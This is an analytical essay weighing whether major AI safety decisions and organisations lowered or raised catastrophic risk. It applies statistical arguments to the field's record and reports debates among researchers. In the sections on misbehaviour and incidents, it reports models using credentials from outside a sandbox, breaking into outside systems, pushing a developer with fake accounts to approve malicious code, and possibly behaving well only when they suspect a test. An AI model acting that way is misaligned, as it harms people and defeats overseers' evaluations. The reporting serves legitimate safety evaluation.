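A hidden common cause can mislead people too. Suppose cautious executives tend to hire safety researchers and to refuse to train dangerous models. Companies with more safety researchers would then have better safety records even if the research achieved nothing, and a reckless company could hire safety researchers without becoming more cautious.

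A measure could also be a good guide to safety interventions on average and still be wrong about OpenAI. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews a study of the proportion of individuals who are harmed even though their surrogate marker improves.

The measures below therefore can't produce a verdict by themselves. They can show whether a claimed effect happened, which is what much of the argument over the six cases is about.

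### Speed and money

Months of acceleration, *m* in the formula, would be the most useful measure, but people can only estimate it. In a list of complaints about Anthropic, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin gives a related figure, that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the list with Dario Amodei's reply.

As a rough illustration, suppose those tasks used to take 26% of researchers' time, Claude now does them instantly, and nothing else has changed. The remaining work takes 74% of the original time, so research goes 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish on scarce computers, the gain is much smaller. Even the 1.35 figure applies only to one company's research, and using it to predict when powerful AI will arrive requires several more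 assumptions.

People with far better information are also unsure. METR saw a great deal of private evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that this material could help other developers speed up. Acceleration is therefore hard to measure in public, because publishing good evidence about it may cause more acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement isn't getting easier either.

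New chips and rivals' discoveries also change the industry's pace, so a speedup doesn't show that any particular decision caused it. Those who accept the overhang argument, or who mainly want medical progress for people alive today, may count some acceleration as a benefit.

Investment is easier to see. Calvin's list included $500 billion in deals for computing power. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call for a slower race. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the deals provide the same computing power regardless of when he signed them.

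Interest rates, chip prices and customer demand all affect investment. The effect of buying chips also depends on who would otherwise have had them. If factories are already producing all they can, a company that buys more leaves fewer for its competitors, and total progress may hardly change. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the most careful of these companies could then count the $500 billion as good news, but someone who expects the orders to pay for new factories would not.

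### Researchers, and policies that bind

Counting safety researchers is difficult because it depends on who qualifies and what they are doing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, told Transformer that he had recently quit his safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough and there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. If he is right, a fall in the number of safety researchers could be a sign of success.

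Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. His move didn't change the number of safety researchers, but it shifted one from working for a company to checking on companies. Few people do that work. Only three people wrote METR's October review of misalignment risk at Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell its shares to the public.

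Salaries and the fame of chatbots affect recruitment as much as any funder's decision. People also value recruits differently depending on what they think the problem is. Those who think the hardest research has to happen in sequence value each recruit less, and critics who think that much safety work mainly makes products easier to sell would leave some researchers out of the total.

The number of companies with a safety policy is the wrong measure of success, because a project can have users, citations and funding and still make things worse. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* treats impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness, and uses "hidden failure" for cases where people can see the adoption but not the lack of effect.

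A better measure is whether a policy ever made a company give up something it wanted. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) describes the model as having crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold. The pause counts in favour of OpenAI's policy, but the company still planned a wide release. The policy may also not have been the only reason for the pause, because OpenAI was under scrutiny for the break-in at Hugging Face.

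A measure that records only whether a developer has a safeguard can miss that the safeguard isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on some traffic from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap covering 133 million chats with contractors. A checklist that marked Anthropic as having biological safeguards would have been wrong about those chats.

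Calvin also objected that Anthropic had added a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. If voluntary policies delay real regulation, as Remmelt Ellen thinks, even a policy that a company follows could do more harm than good.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Companies and evaluators now publish many measurements of model misbehavior, and these come closest to what alignment research is supposed to change. The best example of how to read them is METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July, after calling it very low in February.

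In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

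The reason matters because a model has to be able to cause a catastrophe, has to try, and has to get past the safeguards. Two companies can have the same risk today and very different prospects, as these invented numbers show:

| | Model is able | Tries, if able | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A today | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Company B today | 50% | 2% | 10% | 0.1% |
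| Company A with a stronger model | 90% | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| Company B with a stronger model | 90% | 2% | 10% | 0.18% |

METR's explanation makes Anthropic look more like Company A, though nobody knows the real numbers. It also changes what we can conclude from the low rating about the decision to found Anthropic. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is fairly safe whoever builds it, so we can't credit careful founders for that safety. And if the company speeds up AI, models will become strong enough to cause a catastrophe sooner.

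It may already be getting harder to judge risk low on the grounds that a model's capabilities are limited. In October 2025, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of that model's limited capabilities. In June 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do, though it still thought Mythos 5 was unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was also low for July's models, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

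The October review also had limits. METR based it only on Anthropic's internal report and called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

### Models that suspect a test

Measured misbehaviour has fallen sharply in Anthropic's newest models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (November 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running AI safely. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

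Better training would explain this, but so would a greater ability to recognize tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic had listed among the limitations of its risk report the possibility that such awareness was more common than the company believed.

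According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic had already disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. The article also reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. In one of the institute's tests, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

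Looking only at cases where the model shows no suspicion would leave far too little data for a comparison. If the model shows suspicion in 96% of tests, a thousand tests leave 40 such cases, and if it misbehaved in 3% of those, evaluators would expect to see misbehavior about once. A model that doesn't mention a test may also still suspect one.

People can therefore interpret the same good score in opposite ways, depending on whether they expect models to scheme. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is optimistic about the trend, because models have become better aligned on several measures as they became more capable, and there has been no sign of very significant scheming. It adds that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and that people would struggle even to measure it if models became schemers. To someone who already expects scheming, a fall from 39%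 to 3.1% might mean that the model has learned when it needs to behave well. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer early in 2026 that the field was still working on "easy mode", since models weren't really superhuman yet.

### Incidents and government capacity

A count of real incidents doesn't depend on whether a model believes a test is real, but it depends heavily on how hard people look. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing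 else as serious.

Changing which transcripts went into the total made the incident rate look more than 2,500 times lower, from three in 141,000 (one in 47,000) to four in 481 million (one in 120 million). All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet while it was told that it had no access. A more careful partner might have prevented them without any change to the model.

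An incident can lower the risk if it frightens people in time. X-Risk Daily reported, for example, that the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Those who think only a visible accident will persuade companies and governments to act may prefer a few small accidents to none, though they can only hope the accidents stay small.

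Governments' ability to act is the hardest of these measures to quantify. One figure is the number of companies that had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, which stood at six in early December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Britain's discovery of what Mythos 5 had done to a software developer is perhaps better evidence, because a government body found a serious problem in a leading model by testing it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* is much more pessimistic about governments, calling their capacity for inaction "hard to overestimate".

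Elections, wars and scandals change what governments can do, and counting new laws can mislead. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law, though Calvin thought some of its provisions were good. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. So the number of AI laws could rise while governments' power to stop a dangerous model fell. People who fear a government monopoly on advanced AI have a more basic objection, because a state that can inspect and halt every AI company may also be able to take over a company.

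### The measures applied to the six cases

The table uses the usual reading of each measure, which treats speed, money, misbehaviour and incidents as bad and the other three as good. "Better" means the case probably moved the measure in the direction that lowers risk, compared with what would have happened otherwise, and "worse" means the opposite. "Disputed" means informed people disagree about the direction. "Unclear" means too little public evidence exists for a useful argument.

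| Measure | Early warnings | DeepMind | OpenAI | 2017 grant | RLHF and ChatGPT | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | worse | worse | worse | **disputed** | worse | **disputed** |
| Investment | worse | worse | worse | little change | worse | worse |
| Safety researchers | better | better | **disputed** | **disputed** | **disputed** | **disputed** |
| Policies that bind | unclear | unclear | **disputed** | unclear | little change | **disputed** |
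| Measured misbehaviour | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | **disputed** | **disputed** |
| Incidents | unclear | unclear | **disputed** | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Government capacity | better | unclear | better | little change | better | **disputed** |

Some of these disputes are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the 2017 grant or Anthropic's founding slowed AI down at first. Others are about the quality of the work, such as whether Anthropic's many safety researchers can succeed. Judging the effect on government capacity requires weighing the laws that Anthropic's scaling policy helped shape against the company's lobbying on SB 1047.

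Adding up the cells would be a mistake because the "worse" for OpenAI's acceleration could mean six months or three years, and that difference could outweigh everything else in its column.

The rows on misbehaviour and incidents are nearly empty for the older cases because there was hardly anything to measure in 2010, yet these are two of the places where a defender would most like to find safety gains. Better records from the start would help future judges fill this gap, though nobody in 2010 could have used them to predict how a language model would behave.

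### Writing the test down first

A decision is much easier to score if the people responsible for it write down what they expect before they act. Suppose that in January 2027 a foundation considers paying for better ways to grade AI work that people can't easily check. It expects the grant to reduce risk by 0.2 percentage points, but also to bring powerful AI forward by one month, because companies could use the same methods to train more capable models. The grant leaves total risk unchanged if *r* is 0.2 points a month. It lowers risk by 0.15 points at the low value used for the earlier cases, 0.05, and raises it by 0.37 points at the high value, 0.57.

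The *crux* of a decision is the belief that, if changed, would reverse the decision. For this grant, the crux is how much harm a lost month does, which depends on whether AI is about to automate its own development. A trustee who thinks it is should vote against the grant even if the method works perfectly. The foundation should record the trustees' disagreement about this instead of reporting a vague consensus that the work looks promising.

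The foundation can make predictions about the steps on either side of *r*, even though it can't check *r* itself. It might give a 60% chance that two leading companies will use the method to check their models for deception by January 2029, and a 30% chance that one will first use it to train a commercial product. The *Brier score*, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The second forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if a company does use the method for a product first, and 0.09 if none does. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

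The foundation should also predict what will happen without the grant, perhaps by naming another team and guessing when it will reach the same result. That guess is harder to grade, because the grant may affect the other team too. But it would at least stop the foundation from deciding afterwards that the harm would have happened anyway and that the benefit came entirely from its grant.

Public forecasts about AI already get this kind of scrutiny. In *AI #181* (August 2026), Mowshowitz judged that the predictions for 2026 in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from AI Futures Project, had mostly come true. This is a good record on the pace of AI, but it doesn't show whether publishing the scenario made anyone safer. Testing that would have required separate predictions about what readers would do.

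Some people will estimate that their decision is about as likely to do harm as good. Holden Karnofsky, who arranged the 2017 grant, has said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the odds of such work doing good tend to be worse than 51 to 49, though he still thinks it is worth doing (quoted at length in *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*). At such odds, a record of the considerations that decided the matter is more useful than the percentage, because a small change in any of them could reverse the conclusion.

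A review date matters because people otherwise tend to look back only after something dramatic has happened. Open Philanthropy wrote good questions for its OpenAI grant and set a date, but apparently published no answers. In its June 2026 progress report, METR argues for assessing whole companies at regular intervals instead of checking one model when it goes on sale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. A fixed window makes it harder for a company to choose a flattering moment, and the assessment can include models the public never sees. A funder might choose two dates, one when the early measures should have moved and another when it expects to know more about the crux.

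Outside reviewers can catch errors that insiders miss. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A review that only marked the conclusion right or wrong would not have shown how weak Anthropic's argument was.

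Reviewers also need the right to publish. The terms improved during 2026, and by November METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's own findings depended on it. Independence is harder to arrange in such a small field. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, co-wrote the company's first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), with three others, and two more people reviewed it internally before METR gave an outside opinion. METR hires from the companies it assesses, as Benton's move shows, and shares many of their assumptions about AI. So a funder or founder should also choose at least one reviewer who opposed the decision from the start, and agree in advance to publish what that person writes.

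## What a count of the cases says about the field's reliability

A count of how the field's earlier big ideas turned out is much weaker evidence about whether to trust its next one than it seems. This is true even if a judge scores four of the six cases negative.

### Four negatives out of six

The judge wants to know what share of the field's major decisions do more harm than good. A standard method starts from a *prior*, which spreads probability over the possible answers before any evidence comes in. Someone with no opinion can use a uniform prior, in which every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Statisticians write this as Beta(1, 1). Each negative verdict adds one to the first number and each positive verdict adds one to the second, so four negatives and two positives give

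**Beta(1 + 4, 1 + 2) = Beta(5, 3)**

The mean of this distribution is 5 / (5 + 3) = 0.625. The judge's best guess is therefore that 62.5% of the field's major decisions backfire, with a 95% chance that the true share is between about 29% and 90%. Even if the count is taken at face value, there is nearly a one in four chance that most of the decisions do good.

This method wrongly treats the six cases as independent trials. Some of them helped to cause others, and all six verdicts depend on *r*, the risk that each lost month adds. A judge who decides that *r* is very high will turn several verdicts negative at once, without learning anything new about any of the cases.

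Survey statisticians correct for linked answers with the formula

**effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)**

where ρ is 0 if the cases are independent and 1 if they all have to come out the same way. With six cases and ρ at 0.8, this gives

6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2

so the six verdicts are worth little more than one. If two-thirds of that evidence is negative, the distribution becomes Beta(1.8, 1.4). The mean falls to 56%, and the 95% range widens to between 10% and 96%. Before looking at any cases, the judge's range was 2.5% to 97.5%. Nobody has measured ρ, and 0.8 is only a guess, but even at 0.3 the six cases are worth just 2.4.

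The judge may also score some cases wrongly. Epidemiologists face this problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test, and they use the Rogan–Gladen formula:

**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Here *sensitivity* is the share of harmful decisions that the judge correctly scores negative, and *specificity* is the share of beneficial ones that the judge correctly scores positive. If both are 60%, the estimate is

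(0.667 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) = 1.33

But 133% of the field's decisions can't have backfired. The formula gives an impossible result because this judge is not much more accurate than a coin flip. On average, the judge would rate 3.6 of the six decisions negative if all had backfired and 2.4 if none had. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 1.2, as much as the gap between those averages. Four negatives are only 2.25 times as likely if all six decisions backfired as if none did.

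The table shows how accurate a judge has to be before the correction gives a usable answer.

| Share of cases the judge scores correctly | Estimated share that backfired |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 70% | 92% |
| 60% | 133% (impossible) |

Informed estimates of *r* range from about 0.01 to 0.57 percentage points a month, so a judge who scored only 60% of these cases correctly might be doing well.

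### Decisions missing from the count

The six cases are not a random sample either. They attract attention because they were large and because people dispute them, and hardly anyone disputes a grant that plainly worked. Suppose the field made 300 decisions and 60 of them backfired. If one in 15 failures became a famous dispute, but only one in 120 successes did, there would be four disputed failures and two disputed successes. Someone who counted only those six cases would find a failure rate of 67%, when the real rate was 20%.

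A low failure rate wouldn't prove that the field's record was good. If 299 modest successes each removed 0.005 percentage points of risk and one large failure added 2 points, the field would have raised the risk by about half a point despite a failure rate of 1 in 300. People who worry about the six cases can reasonably argue that the largest decisions matter most.

The count also leaves out harm that people avoided by doing nothing. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, gives an example in a comment on Ngo's *What just happened?*. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed giving language models space to write out their thoughts, and building software around them to let them act. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing about them and went back to theory. It then struggled for several years to keep staff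 and raise money. Kulveit complains that people get almost no credit for "steps not taken".

Other companies soon developed both ideas, so the group's silence probably didn't delay either idea much. Still, a fair record of the field's judgement would include decisions like this, but nobody has a list of them.

### DiGiovanni's pessimistic induction

In the philosophy of science, the pessimistic induction is the argument that scientists will probably abandon many of their present theories, because they have abandoned most of the ones they once accepted. Anthony DiGiovanni uses a similar argument about attempts to do good. He is a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works on *s-risks*, or risks of suffering on an enormous scale.

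The induction supports one premise of a larger argument. DiGiovanni's 2026 summary of the argument sets it out roughly as follows:

- To prefer one act to another for the good of everyone, however distant, you need some reason to expect that an ideally rational version of yourself would give it a higher expected value.
- If you understand the consequences too coarsely, you have no such reason.
- Everyone does understand the consequences of their acts too coarsely, partly because there are important possibilities that nobody has thought of yet.

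DiGiovanni calls this last problem *unawareness*. It rarely matters in daily life. People can trust that a sandwich won't kill them because they know how food works and have safely eaten sandwiches before. Somebody trying to improve the far future has little understanding of how it works and, in DiGiovanni's view, a history of discovering considerations that made a seemingly good plan look bad.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help distant generations. That person might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never have considered promoting science. Campaigns against eating beef, which seem good for animals, could backfire if people switch to chicken, because farmers have to raise many more animals to produce the same amount of meat. DiGiovanni also lists the early warnings about AI.

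The estimate of a project's net effect can change from beneficial to harmful even if nobody discovers a new harm. Under the formula *r* × *m* − *b*, a project that adds 0.3 percentage points of risk through acceleration and removes 0.5 through safety gains is beneficial. If further research shows that the safety gains remove only 0.2, it is harmful.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, represents the value of an act by a range instead of a single number. On this view, one act is better than another only if it is better under every reasonable way of filling in what people don't know. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that the next project will probably do harm.

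The AI company in the earlier example could do anything from lowering the risk by 0.44 points to raising it by 2.9, depending on *r*. If it finds another 0.1 points of safety gains, the range runs from a reduction of 0.54 to an increase of 2.8. Someone who had thought the good and bad effects were exactly equal would now want the company to go ahead, but someone who accepts the whole range still couldn't tell whether it should.

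DiGiovanni's argument gives critics little reason to trust AI safety less than other fields. Pausing AI or refusing to found a company also has effects that nobody has thought of, so the argument would leave people clueless about those choices as well. It also applies to anyone who cares about consequences over the whole future, whether or not they work on AI safety.

### Were the risks unknown or misjudged?

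In a 2026 discussion of the induction, one reader objected that the AI example shows a more ordinary mistake, in which people knew about a risk but misestimated it. Bostrom had named the attention hazard by 2011, and the reader remembered someone saying at a conference in 2015 that MIRI was doing net harm for this reason. The reader guessed that most people behind the early warnings already thought their work could do either good or harm.

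The six cases mostly support this objection. Scott Alexander and Hoffman warned about OpenAI early on, Habryka says he did the same about RLHF, and Anthropic's founders themselves wrote about the danger of acceleration. DeepMind fits less well, because its founders could hardly have foreseen what the sale to Google would lead to.

DiGiovanni replied that people were only *coarsely aware* of these risks. They knew in general terms that warnings could backfire, but gave the danger too little weight because they couldn't see the specific steps that would lead to it. On this view, such cases still support the induction, because today's plans may also have dangers that people can describe only generally.

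That is plausible, but if we apply it too freely, no example could count against the induction, because people can describe almost any harm in outline beforehand but in detail only afterwards. A fairer test is whether the missing details would have changed the decision. With those details, Hassabis might have tried harder to keep DeepMind independent. Anthropic's founders already had most of the details in their own case and went ahead.

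The same reader had noticed that effective altruists used to talk a lot about undiscovered considerations that might overturn their priorities, and now mostly refine ideas they had by around 2016. A long period without reversals would weaken the induction from past reversals to future ones. But the reader admitted that people may have stopped finding such considerations because they stopped looking properly.

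Ngo objects that people also face unprecedented choices in their own lives, such as whether to emigrate to a new continent, and don't seem clueless about them. DiGiovanni answers that people understand such choices far better than they understand the whole future. One critic replied that nobody has said exactly how much understanding is enough. The argument remains unsettled, even though Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, offered up to $50,000 for a solution or a decisive critique.

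Ngo also compared the AI safety movement to an adolescent, whose mistakes may matter less than what it learns from them. DiGiovanni asked why this was more likely than the damage already done mattering most. The lessons are worth less if the harm is irreversible, as extinction would be.

### Working against one's own goals

Ngo agrees that nobody can reliably add up the consequences, but he still thinks the record gives reason to distrust the field. In *What just happened?* he calls the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals *pessimization*. He argues against trusting people who do this with great power, and against trusting a community that fails to hold them accountable.

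An analogy helps explain why Ngo thinks he can skip the calculation. If much of the staff of an anti-smoking charity ended up designing cigarettes, donors could reasonably stop giving before anyone had estimated how many people died as a result. He thinks the field likewise did the opposite of what it planned, while some of its members became rich and powerful.

Ngo's explanation is that people can easily find a story in which the job they want reduces risk, and that those around them rarely challenged such stories because the community highly valued charitable interpretation and was afraid to criticise powerful people. He includes himself in this explanation. While writing his history, he found that he had once strongly downvoted an early post on the subject, and he thinks he did so because he feared the post would alienate OpenAI.

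A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff described similar pressure in a comment. Around 2018, the staff guided the company's researchers to answer questions about extinction by saying that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design". Relaxing this guidance took months of internal argument. Middle managers who lacked the technical background to see that powerful AI might be near resisted the change, so the founders' own concern about catastrophe hadn't shaped what their employees felt free to say.

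Ngo imagines a movement in 1905 that foresees how terrible a war between the great powers would be. Its warnings inspire governments to set up new weapons departments. Some of its leaders join those departments to make weapons more accurate, hoping to spare civilians, and their success attracts huge investment. After a while, he argues, nobody can tell the members who are trying to prevent a war from those who are making excuses or lying, so the movement can no longer act together, even if many members are sincere.

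### Marks's reply

Sam Marks of Anthropic takes this criticism seriously. He says he has followed much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, and that if their work made things worse, he should stop. But he isn't convinced that it did, because he thinks Ngo assumes its benefits were close to zero. Marks would welcome an argument that didn't require weighing all the consequences, but he doesn't think Ngo has found one.

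Ngo answered that the comparison Marks wants requires counterfactuals that nobody can evaluate reliably. He cares more about how much people were deceiving themselves, and would first ask whether a person's way of reasoning is easy to corrupt.

Marks is right that Ngo can't avoid counterfactuals completely. Claiming that the field did the opposite of what it planned requires comparing alignment and capabilities with what they would have been without the field. One commenter asked Ngo what the balance would look like if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research, and it might be worse. But Ngo's argument has the advantage of not depending on *r*, the term people know least about, because the field can fail at its own plan whether or not a lost month adds much risk.

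Marks also objects to the idea that he works at Anthropic mainly to help it win. He says he would usually be glad for every AI developer to know about his research, which would make little sense if he were trying to put one company ahead. He accepts the comparison with engineers who improve the aim of weapons to spare civilians, though he calls it contentious. Ngo liked the comparison too, and thought it explained why Marks now publishes less. Marks had given several reasons for publishing less, including that some of his work makes models more commercially valuable.

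The two agree more about what people should do next than their argument suggests. Marks thinks speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world. He also thinks it plausible that some safety researchers should leave AI companies for independent evaluators, and that joining a company to gain political influence inside it is currently a weak plan.

### Capabilities were easier

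Another reply is that the field did badly because it chose the harder task. A commenter on the opening essay of Ngo's series suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak. Drawing attention to powerful AI was also bound to make some people race to build it. If there was no feasible way to get a much better balance between alignment and capabilities, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake.

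This would explain the result without assuming bad motives, but it is only a partial defence. If people could have known that the same effort would improve capabilities far more than alignment, they had a reason to avoid research that helped both. They could have studied theory, or waited for companies to build larger models, as Christiano now says he could have done. The defence works best for people who could not have known how hard alignment would be.

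A few people can also ruin the record of a group whose judgement is mostly good. Suppose 50 people each consider a harmful project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. Each person is right 95% of the time, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

AI companies are a likely case of this, because a few founders can start one. Thousands of people may have heard the warnings and sensibly stayed away. So the existence of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence about the average member of the field, but stronger evidence that the field had no way to stop its boldest members. This weakens Ngo's case against the community in general, though not his complaint that it kept supporting those members afterwards.

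Wei Dai thinks Ngo is too kind to the early field when he argues that money, power and bad incentives led people away from the clearer thinking of the first years. Dai points out that MIRI planned to have a small team, perhaps with only one philosopher, build a self-improving AI long before it had much money or power. He takes this as a sign that humans are bad at strategy and philosophy in general. Ngo replied that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve hard theoretical problems, and MIRI built no dangerous machine when it didn't solve them.

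That difference in consequences is important, but Dai's point about judgement still holds. A plan can be harmless because the people behind it were careful, or because they never got far enough to do damage.

Kulveit's objection is more practical. He thinks most people can't keep giving up money and status for years without their beliefs gradually shifting until the tempting job seems harmless or even helpful. Intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people find better justifications. He also noticed an awkward feature of Ngo's examples. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became famous for integrity by leaving OpenAI and criticising it. If he had been wiser, he might never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him.

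Ngo's conclusion doesn't settle who should have the power instead. He says that alignment researchers think more earnestly about their effect on the world than any other group of their size, and that he knows of no similar group that could resist this much power. A government or a company with no interest in safety might be even less trustworthy. His argument therefore supports limiting everyone's power over AI better than it supports giving that power to someone else.

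### Karnofsky's odds and Clifton's resignation

Two people who have led organisations in or near the field made narrower statements than the admission often attributed to them, that they can't tell whether their work helps.

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* opens by stating that Holden Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. That number is a paraphrase, as a footnote explains. Karnofsky was speaking on the 80,000 Hours episode *Holden Karnofsky on unexploited opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), which was recorded in July 2025, when he already worked at Anthropic, and released that October. He accepted that work with a small scope might have 60/40 odds of doing good. For the much larger effects that draw people to AI, he thought the odds would get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a very small positive amount, as people learned about more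 considerations.

Karnofsky said that as people learn more, the chance of doing good falls towards 50% but stays above it. He did not estimate a 49% chance of harm. He then called AI safety a great cause and said he was excited to work in it, while accepting that his total impact might turn out to be negative.

Such small odds can still justify the work if enough is at stake. When success and failure are equally large, the expected gain is

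**(2*p* − 1) × size of the effect**

where *p* is the chance of doing good. At 60% the gain is 0.2 times the size of the effect, and at 50.1% it is 0.002 times the size. The long shot is therefore better if its effects are more than 100 times as large, which someone who hopes to prevent extinction can easily believe.

It is hard to know that *p* is 50.1% and not 49.9%, and if it were 49.9%, the same large stakes would make the work very harmful in expectation. Distinguishing a success rate of 60% from an even chance with the usual 95% confidence would take about 100 independent, correctly judged cases. For 51% it would take about 10,000, and for 50.1% nearly a million. The six cases here are worth perhaps 1.2 independent ones. No record will ever be long enough to reveal Karnofsky's ε, so it has to come from argument.

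Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025 (*Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*). *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* attributes his resignation to reasons similar to Karnofsky's. In his own statement, in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), Clifton wrote that over the previous year or so he had become convinced that nobody can tell whether work to reduce s-risks lowers or raises expected suffering. He thought it plausible that the same was true of attempts to improve total welfare in general. He did not mention any of the six cases or say that AI safety had backfired.

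Clifton did not leave the field completely. He stayed at CLR part-time, mainly to help with the transition, and took a part-time job at the funder Polaris Ventures to lead its animal welfare grants and help with its AI grants. Given his overall moral views, he thought animal welfare was more likely to be worthwhile, but he was not confident that it avoided the problem either.

The other researchers on CLR's conceptual team, including DiGiovanni, had come to a view similar to his, but the board and the remaining staff had not. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, wrote that they took the arguments seriously but remained convinced that CLR's work should continue. The resignation and the pessimistic induction come from the same small team, so counting them as two independent warnings would repeat the mistake of counting six linked cases as six separate ones.

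Karnofsky and Clifton also responded differently to their doubts. Karnofsky thinks people should act on their best guess, however slight. Clifton concluded there was no best guess to act on, so he had to choose a job for other reasons. Even if they agreed completely about what happened at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, they could still make different choices, because they disagree about how to decide when the evidence is inconclusive.

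### Forecasts, motives and governance

If the field made serious mistakes, what it should change depends on the kind of mistake. A bad forecast, a distorted motive and a lack of power to carry out a good decision can all cause the same harm.

The clearest forecasting errors in the six cases are technical. DeepMind's leaders thought language models were of minor importance, and Christiano's estimate of how large models would have to be before debate became useful was about 100 times too low. Most of the people who made these errors had nothing to gain from being wrong. The remedy is to write forecasts down, score them, and give more weight to people whose forecasts prove accurate.

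Errors of motive need a different remedy. One possible example is Altman's overhang argument, which his later plans for chip factories contradicted. If he wanted to build AI quickly and was looking for a justification, more training in forecasting would only have helped him find better ones. Reducing the reward or letting other people decide would help more. Wei Dai gave up such a reward when he turned down shares in Anthropic that he thought would bias him.

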